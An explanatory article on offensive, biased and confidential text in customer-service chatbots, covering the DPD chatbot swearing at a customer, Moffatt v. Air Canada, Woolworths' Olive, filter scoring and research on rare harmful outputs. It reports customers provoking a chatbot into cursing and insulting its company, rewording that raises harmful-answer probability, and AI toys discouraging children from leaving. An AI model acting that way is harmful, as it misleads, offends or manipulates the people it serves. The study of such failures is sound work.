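# Inappropriate, biased and sensitive content in the free-form answers of customer-facing language models

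## What a customer-facing language model does, and which answers are unacceptable

A customer-facing language model is a program that writes replies to a company's customers, in a chat window, an app or an e-mail, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Banks, shops, airlines and delivery firms use such models to answer questions about orders, refunds and accounts, and customers often read the replies before any employee does. Some replies contain factual errors, such as an outdated price or an invented rule. Others contain things no company would want an employee to say to a customer, such as an insult, a stereotype or a stranger's address. Companies try to catch these with automatic checks, which sometimes miss bad answers or block good ones.

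Bad answers from the support chatbot of the delivery company DPD made the news in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician from London, was looking for a missing parcel and could not get the chatbot to put him through to a person. According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), he asked for a joke and a poem, and the chatbot provided both. The poem described a bot "useless at providing help" and ended with the bot's shutdown and general rejoicing. The chatbot also wrote that it was barred from cursing, but cursed when he asked it to. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that he also told it to exaggerate its hatred of the company, and it replied that DPD was "the worst delivery firm in the world". One of the posts about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

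DPD switched off the AI part of the chat. It told reporters that it had used an AI component successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, but it did not explain what the update had changed. Beauchamp had requested everything the chatbot wrote, which makes the case milder than an unprompted insult. But his requests were simple ones that a tester would try early in red-teaming, where people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail.

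### Prepared replies and composed replies

An older, rule-based chatbot could not have written that poem. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes rule-based chatbots as programs in which a decision tree or a list of keywords triggers one of a limited set of preset replies. A bank's bot might offer only a menu with "check my balance" and "make a payment". Its output is bounded, which means that it comes from a range somebody fixed in advance, as a number, a label or an approved reply does. A person wrote every sentence the bot can display, though it may still pick the wrong reply.

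A generative assistant produces free-form output, meaning text that a model composes word by word, with no fixed list of permitted answers. Companies have good reasons to want this. The CFPB collected complaints from bank customers caught in what it called "doom loops", in which a bot kept repeating the same useless text and offered no way to reach a human. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a technical report for the American research organisation MITRE, noted that earlier researchers had trouble showing that conventional chatbots were any better than a page of frequently asked questions. A language model can respond to a question that nobody foresaw, but nobody has checked its response beforehand, and free text is much harder to limit than a menu of fixed answers.

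Many systems combine a language model with scripted answers, and from outside it can be hard to tell which part produced a given line. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, runs on a language model, and in early 2026 it puzzled shoppers by talking about its mother. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), these lines seem to have come from an old decision tree rather than from the model. It used scripts that people had written years before, and apparently triggered them whenever a customer typed something resembling a date of birth.

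### The path of one answer

Suppose a customer of an online shop types, "My parcel is marked as delivered but it isn't here. Where is it?" The shop's software may first run the message through a filter, an automatic check that can stop or change a message or an answer. It may also check whether the company has an approved reply for that type of question. Stanley and Lettie recommend this combination for high-stakes questions because it limits how much depends on the model. A missing parcel is routine, so the question goes to the model.

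The software places the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model, before the customer's message. These instructions might tell the model to discuss only orders and returns, to stay polite, never to promise a refund and never to give out a third person's details. In the next step, called retrieval, the software fetches documents or customer records and gives them to the model as material for its answer. In this case it finds the help page on missing parcels and the delivery record, which shows that the driver left the box with a J. Marsh at number 14. The record might also hold a mobile number and an employee's remark that this customer complains a lot. The model can use everything the software gives it, whether or not the customer ought to see it.

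The model then writes. It works in tokens, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one, usually from among the likelier ones, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. After "The driver left your parcel with", the candidates might include "a" (leading to "a neighbour") and "J" (leading to the neighbour's name). The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

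P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

where "prompt" stands for the system prompt, the retrieved material and the customer's message together. An instruction in the system prompt enters this calculation only as more text. "Never give out a third person's details" makes the name less likely, perhaps very much less likely, but it does not strike the name from the list of possible tokens. The DPD chatbot could therefore produce a sentence about being barred from cursing and, a little later, a curse.

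Before the customer sees the finished answer, a second filter may examine it. Some filters look for listed words or for patterns such as card numbers. Others, called guard models, are themselves language models that check text against a list of prohibited content. If the filter finds nothing, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise, the customer may get a fallback answer, a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that here, but I can connect you to a colleague." Stanley and Lettie divide the route from input to display into six phases and put human review just before display, but live chats usually skip this phase.

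### Three kinds of unacceptable content

In June 2024, Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI systems. They found 135 entries that mentioned chatbots or language models, and kept the 52 in which the generated text caused or could have caused harm. They sorted the risks into ten categories. Several concern false information, bad advice or emotional attachment to a chatbot, and three cover text that is offensive, biased or confidential.

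**Inappropriate content** is abusive, sexual, off-brand or off-limits. The DPD exchange contains two of these kinds. The swearing is toxic, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or sexual language as scored by a classifier or by human raters. The poem is off-brand but contains hardly a rude word, so a filter that checks only for toxicity could well pass it. Cataloguers also classify the episode differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 631* carries the machine-assigned label "exposure to toxic content", while Stanley and Lettie list it under disrespectful opinions, with criticism of the company as the outcome.

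**Biased content** treats groups of people differently or stereotypes them. Suppose a man asks a car dealer's assistant about loan terms and gets the interest rate and a repayment table, while a woman who asks the same question is told to bring her husband to the showroom. The second reply is an obvious stereotype. If the assistant had only left out the table, she could not have known that it had treated her differently. Stanley and Lettie group openly discriminatory language with toxic material and keep a separate category for statements that are not obviously false or harmful but could still lead to biased decisions. They found no incidents of the second kind in the database and had to draw on other reports for that category. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that such answers are rare, since a customer who sees only one answer has little to report to a newspaper.

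**Sensitive content** is personal, confidential or internal. Personal data is information that identifies a person or is about an identifiable person, such as J. Marsh's mobile number sent to whoever asked about the parcel. A company's unpublished discount limits are confidential but not personal, and the employee's remark about the complaining customer is both personal and internal. Such text can be polite and still do harm because it is accurate.

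Whether any of these labels fits a sentence depends on which company's assistant says it and to whom. "Use a water-based lubricant with latex condoms" is sound advice from a pharmacy's assistant but inappropriate from a toy shop's. "Your parcel is with J. Marsh at number 14" may be just what the addressee needs, provided that the company has decided to name neighbours and knows who is asking. Sent to a stranger, the same words disclose where somebody lives and that they were at home. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) describes how the financial commentator David Birch asked whether he could merge two Virgin Money savings accounts and was told not to "use words like that". The word "virgin" might be worth checking in another service, but here it was part of the product's name. The reply came from one of the bank's older chatbots, not its newer assistant,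 and the bank said that more was involved than a single forbidden word.

### Why the company answers for the text

A company may not be able to disown what its chatbot says by attributing the words to the software supplier or to the chatbot itself. Air Canada tried something close to this in a small-claims case, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

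Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that a customer who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the same website, which said that the fares could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare both ways and applied for the refund within the week. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline refused to pay.

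Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had included a link, but Rivers said Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

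The case concerned a false statement, not an offensive one. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the customer reasonably relied on something untrue or misleading and suffered a loss as a result, and a customer whom a chatbot insults has not relied on anything. A claim over a slur or a leaked address would probably have to rest on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or data protection. The tribunal's refusal to let a company disown its chatbot's text may still apply to such claims, since that reasoning did not depend on what was wrong with the text or on the technology that produced it. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, although Stanley and Lettie count the case among their 52 incidents.

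A small-claims ruling binds few other courts. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, point out that it has no force in South Africa, where no reported case has tested the question, though they expect judges there to find it persuasive. In 2026 a higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, also held a company liable, after a cosmetic-treatment firm's chatbot falsely presented two of its doctors as specialists. A commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party but allowed an appeal. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision, though a Californian law of 2025 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying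 with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm built it, and that breaches of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

### How to score a filter

A company responsible for the text needs more than one figure to judge how well its filter works. For example, a filter might flag 28 of 1,000 answers, catching 8 of the 10 unacceptable ones but also flagging 20 harmless ones.

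- **Recall** is the share of unacceptable texts that the filter catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are in fact unacceptable, here 8 of 28, or about 29%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of acceptable texts that the filter wrongly flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is about 0.42 in this example. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same filter's 2% false alarm rate, even though most of the answers it stopped were acceptable.

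## Why free text can fail in more ways than a number or a label

A bank customer writes, "You raised the interest rate on my card and nobody told me why." Three automatic systems might work on this complaint. A classifier labels it "rates and fees", "fraud" or "service", and the label determines which team receives it. A scoring model recalculates the customer's credit score so the team can check whether the increase fits the bank's rules. A language model writes the reply.

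The classifier has 3 possible outputs. The scoring model has 551 if it uses the scale from 300 to 850, the general range of the scores that the American company FICO supplies to lenders. The language model has 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible outputs if its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and the reply is 100 tokens long.

A tester can list in advance every kind of mistake possible with the labels and scores, but not with the free-text reply. The tester could read all 3 labels and all 551 numbers in an hour and confirm that none of them insults anybody or contains a telephone number. A customer could still get the wrong label or score, but the only possible mistakes are that the complaint goes to the wrong team or that the score is too high or too low.

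### Most sequences never appear

The figure of 10^500 overstates the problem, because nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that the model will never produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many plausible ones remain, using the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens the model chooses from at each step. The branching factor is 1 if the next token is always certain and 100,000 if all 100,000 tokens are always equally likely. It is calculated as the exponential of the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) per token, so an answer of N tokens with branching factor b has about b^N effective sequences.

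Meta's instruction-tuned model Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28 on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, which gives about 50 billion (5 × 10^10) sequences over 100 tokens. Another tuned model had a branching factor of 2.17 when it wrote stories, under somewhat looser sampling settings, which gives about 4 × 10^33. A reply about an interest rate is probably less varied than a story, but even the lower count is large.

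The company does not need to read them all. It needs to know how likely the model is to produce any of the unacceptable ones, including rare ones that hardly affect the branching factor. If x is everything the model receives, P(y | x) is the probability of an answer y, the product of its token probabilities as described earlier. If U is the set of all unacceptable answers, then

P(bad | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every y in U.

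Each unacceptable reply may be extremely unlikely, but their total probability can still matter. Ten million unacceptable replies with a probability of one in a trillion each add up to one in 100,000. The model's most likely reply may be flawless, and it gives no information about this total. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful requests: two models may both refuse a request even though one gives much more total probability to harmful continuations.

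Nobody can calculate the sum exactly for a real model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a token and each leaf is a complete answer. The tree is far too large to search in full, so the paper's program follows only the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true total cannot be lower than this partial sum.

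In one test, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answer, but this was too little evidence to rule out a nearly 10% chance of one. With the same budget, a search for harmful answers proved lower bounds on that chance, the highest being 1.3 in a million, which varied with the sampling settings. The harmful answers it found began with a warning that robbery is a serious crime and then described methods.

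Answers with such small probabilities do appear when many people ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an e-mail that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

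Part of this rise could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give about 63% of the requests a "harmful" answer. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, because Olmo's figure was only 17.9%. Few bank customers would make these requests, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary support chats.

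The effect of wording may matter more to a company. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that were not meant as tricks. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?" was 5 in a trillion. For the worst rewrite, which asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", it was 1.5 in a thousand. Testing one phrasing can therefore miss most of the risk when customers ask the same question in many ways.

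The number of harmful answers also depends on how many queries a service handles. Angell and colleagues point out that at one harmful answer per million queries, a service with a million queries a day produces about one a day. At the same rate, a shop with 1,000 queries a day would average almost three years between harmful answers.

### Risk is not spread evenly over an answer

There is a simple way to estimate how risk grows with length. If each token has the same small chance e of making the answer unacceptable, independently of all the others, an answer of T tokens fails with probability

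1 − (1 − e)^T.

A very small risk per token can lead to a noticeable number of unacceptable replies a day. With an illustrative risk of e = 0.00001 per token, the chance that a reply of T = 200 tokens is unacceptable is 1 − 0.99999^200, or about 0.2%. A bank that sent 10,000 such replies a day would expect about 20 unacceptable ones.

The formula has been part of a broader dispute about language models. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes it as the "snowballing errors" criticism, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others put into mathematical form. They argued that small errors at each step must add up until a long answer is almost certain to go wrong.

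The formula is partly right, but e should not be the same at every step and in every conversation. Let e_t be the probability that token t spoils an answer that was acceptable until then. The probability of a bad answer is then exactly 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_T), provided that later words cannot repair a spoiled answer. That condition is reasonable for a leaked address, but less so for a clumsy remark that the next sentence corrects.

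Some tokens affect the rest of an answer much more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, replaced single tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. They found many "forking tokens", where one choice changed the outcome, and some of these were punctuation marks or spaces. In one quiz question, the model was likely to name the right actress, Robin Tunney, until a single token after which it switched to Mia Sara. Similarly, one token in the reply about the missing parcel determines whether the reply names the neighbour.

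Errors also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Models that worked through the steps before answering were largely unaffected.

Rude language may spread in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a selection of highly toxic outputs, the kind of toxic language in the prompt often reappeared in the response. If so, e would be higher from the start in a reply to a furious customer.

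Suppose the risk is clustered so that 999 of 1,000 conversations carry none, while in the remaining, hostile one each token has a 1% chance of being unacceptable. The average risk per token is still 0.00001, but the share of 200-token answers that go wrong falls to about 0.09%, less than half the earlier figure, because the bad tokens tend to fall in the same answers. About 87% of the answers in the hostile conversation will be unacceptable, and a test set of polite questions would produce none of them.

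Many token-level errors do not matter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats an answer as acceptable as long as its total error stays within a budget, so one wrong token makes it unacceptable only if the answer must match a reference exactly. An odd synonym adds almost no error, but a stranger's mobile number is enough to exceed the budget on its own.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that roughly 5–10% of tokens determine whether a long answer is correct. They inferred this from other people's studies and did not measure it themselves. If something similar holds for offensive or private content, removing the polite filler from a reply would barely make it safer.

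### Text is also harder to judge

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) build on US supervisory guidance for older models. They work at the American bank Wells Fargo but give their own views. They distinguish models with bounded output, which includes classification, information retrieval and answers extracted from a document, from models that generate new text. They list risks of generated text that are new or greater than with other models. The table below summarises six of these risks and adds a comparison with a label or a score.

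| Risk | Generated text, according to Bhattacharyya and colleagues | A label or a score |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Nobody can check all the training data, and adapting a model to one business may expose confidential data | The training data may be confidential too, but the output has no room for a name or an address |
| Explainability | Billions of parameters, with no fixed structure in the input or the output | Often easier, as many inputs are named fields such as income |
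| Performance and hallucination | Plausible text may get details wrong, especially financial figures, and checking it takes special metrics or expensive human raters | The output may be wrong, but later events such as missed payments can reveal this |
| Fairness and toxicity | Correct content may come in inappropriate language or carry racial or gender bias from the training data | Groups may get unequal results, without an offensive word |
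| Usage | People may use a general model for tasks that nobody approved | The model usually does one task |
| Reputation | The system may give customers a bad experience or change the terms of their relationship with the bank | An unfair decision may anger customers once they learn of it |

The full list also includes legal, supplier, technology, cyber-security and staffing risks. It is a framework for reviewing models and doesn't measure how much greater each risk is. Most of its examples are tools for employees, such as one that summarizes complaint calls. Four differences matter especially when the text goes to customers.

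**There is no single correct answer to compare with.** According to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, banks built their checks on the assumption that the same inputs give a stable and repeatable output, which they could compare with an assumed mathematical truth. For example, a lender can compare the scores of the borrowers it accepted with whether they later repaid. But a customer asking about a higher interest rate might get a two-line explanation or a long apology, and both might be fine. Comparing the wording with a reference answer does not help much either, because an acceptable answer and a biased one can differ by a single word, as in "Customers often ask about this" and "Foreigners often ask about this".

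**One reply can fail in several ways at once.** The bank's assistant might write, "Don't worry, many women find interest rates confusing. Your husband's card, which he opened in May, has a lower rate, and yours is certain to match it by spring." This reply stereotypes the customer, discloses somebody else's account details and makes a promise the bank may not keep. Because its tone is friendly, a toxicity filter might not flag it.

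Industry rules add further ways to fail. In the Bloomberg study *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that investment firms may not use unsubstantiated or unbalanced statements, among other kinds, to market their services. A message can be courteous and accurate and still break such a rule by leaving out the risks. A credit score can also fail in more than one way, such as by being inaccurate and unfair, but its possible failures are few enough to list.

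**Sampling makes replies vary.** Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two customers who type the same question may read different answers, and an employee investigating a complaint may be unable to reproduce the reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to record all the sampling settings, including those of the random number generator. A company can also set the software to always pick the most likely token. That removes most of the variation between identical requests, but answers will still differ because customers phrase their questions differently and each conversation has its own history.

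**The customer reads the failure directly.** Few older models had this problem. McCallum (2023) explained in *Risk Management for AI Chatbots* that most of them communicated only with trusted internal systems or received inputs that other software had already restricted. A credit score, for example, usually goes into a lending rule, and an employee may look at the result before the applicant hears of it. In a live chat, the customer sees the model's exact words and can take a screenshot.

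### A wider range of failures need not mean more harm

Having more ways to fail does not necessarily make a chatbot more dangerous than a scoring model. Gehrmann and colleagues use the OECD's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The number of ways a system can fail is not part of that definition. A system with only two outputs, "approve" and "decline", can do serious damage if it often picks the wrong one.

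FICO says 90% of top US lenders use its credit scores. Lenders use them to decide whether to approve a customer and at what interest rate. A higher score usually makes it easier to get a loan and may bring a better rate, according to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*. If a faulty model made 5,000 people pay one percentage point too much on loans of 10,000 dollars each, it would cost them about 500,000 dollars in total in the first year, even though every score would still be an ordinary number between 300 and 850. A rude sentence may upset one reader and embarrass the company, but it seldom changes what anybody pays.

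A Massachusetts case shows the kind of harm that regulators fear. Earnest Operations, which lends to students, settled with the state's Attorney General for $2.5 million in July 2025. The Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen customers. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that these models helped decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price. The settlement also covered other consumer protection matters. Because it replaced a court order, no court established how many people the models had harmed.

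Such harm is also hard to see. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Earnest had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014, with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell how the same rules treat other groups. Detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions, and bias in free text requires the same kind of comparison when each reply looks reasonable by itself. The DPD chatbot's swearing, by contrast, was immediately obvious to the customer.

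Free text can also do severe harm. An assistant that gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner may do more damage than a batch of slightly wrong scores. The two kinds of system can also overlap. A chatbot may wrongly tell a customer "You are not eligible for this loan", and the customer may then never apply. Which system does more harm depends on what it controls, how often it fails and who notices, but free-text failures are harder to prevent because a company cannot list them all beforehand and write a rule for each.

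### Designs between a menu and free text

Several designs offer a company a middle option between three labels and 10^500 sequences. They let a language model interpret the customer's message but restrict what it can send back. Each reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system can answer usefully.

The strictest design lets the model send only approved replies. It reads the complaint about the interest rate and picks one of, for example, 200 texts that employees have written and lawyers have checked. It can't insult a customer or reveal an address unless one of those texts does. It can still pick the wrong text, and "Great news, you may qualify for a higher limit!" would offend a customer who has just asked for help with debts. People had also written the lines about a mother that puzzled shoppers at Woolworths. Approved replies also cover far fewer situations than free text.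 If the rate rose for a reason that nobody foresaw, the customer gets a general text or has to wait for an employee. If the customer has no way to reach an employee, this can end in the "doom loops" that bank customers described to the CFPB.

Templates allow more detail. The bank might approve the sentence "Your rate changed from [old rate] to [new rate] on [date] because [reason]", and ordinary software would fill the gaps from the customer's account. A tester can check the sentence once, along with what may go into each gap. The main dangers are that the software fills a gap with another customer's data or that a gap accepts unrestricted text. If "[reason]" comes from an employee's notes, the customer may read "keeps complaining, do not offer discount". A template also cannot answer a follow-up question such as "Would this have happened if I had paid in May?" unless someone has written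 a template for it.

With verbatim quotation, the model selects a passage from the bank's published documents and the software copies it unchanged. A page of 100 sentences contains only 5,050 passages of one or more consecutive sentences, so a company can limit the risk by checking the page itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend testing such simpler methods, including summaries made of extracted sentences, to see whether a generative model is worth the extra complexity.

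Quotation fails when the document contains something the customer should not see, or when the quoted passage leaves out an important exception. A bot that quoted only a sentence about Air Canada's reduced bereavement fares, without the rule against claiming them after travel, could have misled a customer even though the quote was accurate. A model that can only quote also cannot apply the policy to the customer's own account, put it in simpler language or combine two pages into one answer.

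Structured output restricts the model to a form. For the complaint about the interest rate, the form might have three fields: a topic with 10 options, a reason with 8 and a next step with 5. Ordinary software then turns each of the 400 possible combinations into sentences. Unlike an instruction in the system prompt, the software can enforce the form, by setting the probability of every token that does not fit to zero before it selects the next one. A tester can read all 400 results, although the model may still choose the wrong reason for a particular customer. The reply will sound stiff, and it cannot mention anything the form has no option for. Designers may therefore want to add a field for a personal message, which would bring back free-form output and all its possible failures.

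## How unacceptable content gets into an answer

Unacceptable content, such as an insult, may come from web pages the model was trained on, from a product review the software has just fetched, or from a customer who asked for it. The remedy depends on the source. A bank can rewrite its own system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot remove what a supplier's model learned in training.

### Language learned in training

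A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. If people online often answer remarks about immigrants with abuse, the model becomes likely to continue such remarks with abuse.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how easily models reproduce this language in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, a widely used classifier whose score from 0 to 1 estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts, of which about 77,000 were harmless and 22,000 toxic. Five models of the time then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

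GPT-3, the largest of the five, produced at least one toxic continuation (a score of 0.5 or more) for 50% of the harmless prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. The other four models did so for 44% to 60% of the harmless prompts. Each model had 25 tries per prompt, so the risk per continuation was much lower. If all harmless prompts carried the same risk, 50% would correspond to about 2.7% per continuation, and to somewhat more on average if the risk varied between prompts. The classifier also made mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 80 of 100 sampled texts by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Over 25 tries, a false alarm rate of 1% would alone flag 22% of the harmless prompts.

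Even without a prompt, the worst of 100 texts scored above 0.5 on average for each of the five models.

Training text explains at least part of this. The same classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training collection as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. Gehman and colleagues found stronger evidence by training GPT-2 further on extra web documents and repeating the test. The share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text, originally 48%, fell to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after further training on toxic ones.

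### What safety training changes and leaves

The models in that study had learned to continue text and little else. Suppliers of current assistants add a further stage in which the model learns to answer helpfully and politely. In a common version, the model writes several replies to the same message, people or another model mark the better one, and a scoring program learns to predict these choices. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, the best compromise between score and penalty is

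new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × exp(r / β),

where r is the score of answer y to input x, β sets the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "is proportional to". Real training only approximates this. Suppose the original model insulted a complaining customer in 1 of 50 replies, the insults score 8 points less than the polite replies, and β is 1. The odds of an insult then fall by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, which leaves roughly one insult in 146,000 replies.

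The new probability is tiny but not zero, because multiplying by a positive number cannot rule out an answer that the original model could give. The size of the drop depends entirely on the score. If the scoring program rates "People from your area often forget to pay" as highly as a neutral reminder, the remark stays as likely relative to the reminder as it was before. Safety training therefore probably suppresses swearing more thoroughly than polite condescension, which raters may overlook. It also leaves offensive vocabulary in the model, which is useful because an assistant whose training data never included a slur could not understand a customer's complaint about one.

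The percentages from 2020 are a poor guide to an assistant on sale today, and some of the newer figures don't come from ordinary use. The tests by Angell and colleagues (2026), described earlier, started from harmful requests. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media for families, found that 27% of AI toys' outputs were unsuitable for children. But its testers were trying to draw out such answers, and they tested only three toys, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. An answer about drugs can also be unsuitable for a six-year-old without being toxic. A polite customer asking about a delivery presumably meets an insult far less often than either test would suggest, but neither test can show how often.

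A company can tolerate only a low rate of unacceptable answers. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be very problematic for applications.

### A persona that invites familiarity

Many system prompts give the assistant a name, a character and a tone. In 2020, this kind of framing had little effect. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on documents labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic" and then put the non-toxic label before every prompt, but the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell only from 48% to 44%. Current models learn to follow their system prompts, so framing should affect their answers much more, including when the persona is badly chosen.

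A company's own instructions can lead a model to give an inappropriate answer. For example, a phone company's system prompt might read, "You are Zoe, the customer's cheeky best friend. Tease them a little." A customer writes that his payment has failed for the third time, and Zoe replies, "Been shopping again, have we?" Some customers might laugh, but the reply could hurt someone who has just lost his job. The customer did nothing to provoke it, and better safety training might not have prevented it, because the company had asked for teasing.

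AI toys, plush animals and small robots with a chatbot inside, go further in this direction because some manufacturers sell them as companions. Brinsa's *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* recounts a test of Curio's plush toy Grem that Ben Gillenwater, a cybersecurity expert, described to the Californian broadcaster KQED. The toy told him to talk to an adult when he raised sex and drugs, and again when he said he felt sad and lonely. When he then said he had no adults to talk to, it answered, "I can be your friend, and you can talk to me." A filter for sexual or drug-related content would not flag that answer.

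The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, noticed something similar in 2025. Two toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage of its report quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData (2025). A companion persona is the likely cause in both cases, but confirming this would require running the same model with and without it.

A persona can also say inappropriate things that no language model composed. In February 2026, customers complained about phone calls in which Woolworths' AI assistant, Olive, sounded like a model inventing a life story. The Star's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a customer who gave a date of birth and was then told that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Another customer's mother reported that Olive claimed to be a real person and reminisced about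 its own mother's "angry voice".

Woolworths gave a different explanation, which supports the University of Sydney's suggestion of an old script. In Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, a spokesperson said that Olive dates from 2018 and that a number of its birthday responses were written for it. OverSixty, an Australian news site, reported that an employee had set up the family talk many years ago to give the bot a quirky personality. According to The Sizzle's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother*, the company said that the remarks were intentionally scripted rather than hallucinated by AI, and that Olive would stop making them.

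So, on the company's account, the remarks about the mother were scripted. A company might prefer that explanation to one about an uncontrolled model, but the trigger is consistent with it, because a script would produce a fixed line after a date of birth. The statement about birthday lines may not explain everything customers heard. Where it does apply, the fix is to delete the lines, since a better model or a stricter system prompt would not have removed them.

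### Offensive text in the retrieved material

A shopper asks an assistant what other buyers think of a rice cooker. The software fetches twenty reviews, and in one of them a buyer blames a fault on the nationality of the factory's workers and insults them. The model might copy the insult into its summary, or it might write "Some buyers have doubts about Chinese workmanship", which repeats the stereotype politely enough that a toxicity filter would probably accept it.

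Offensive material may affect the tone of an answer even if the model quotes none of it. *GLaM* tested its model on the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and found that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts. The paper connected this with a frequent observation that large language models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their input. Retrieved reviews reach the model in the same stream of text as a prompt, so a page of angry ones could plausibly make a reply harsher. This is an inference from an older model that continued web sentences. An assistant with safety training and an instruction to summarise neutrally should be less susceptible.

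An assistant that retrieves documents can get worse even if nobody at the company changes it. It can pass every test and then repeat a slur the next day because someone posted a review containing it overnight. The company can screen documents before the model receives them, but it can't discard everything offensive, because a customer who asks why it deleted her review may need to see the words that broke the rules. Retrieved records can also put personal data into an answer, which calls for different checks.

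### Customers who provoke or lead the model

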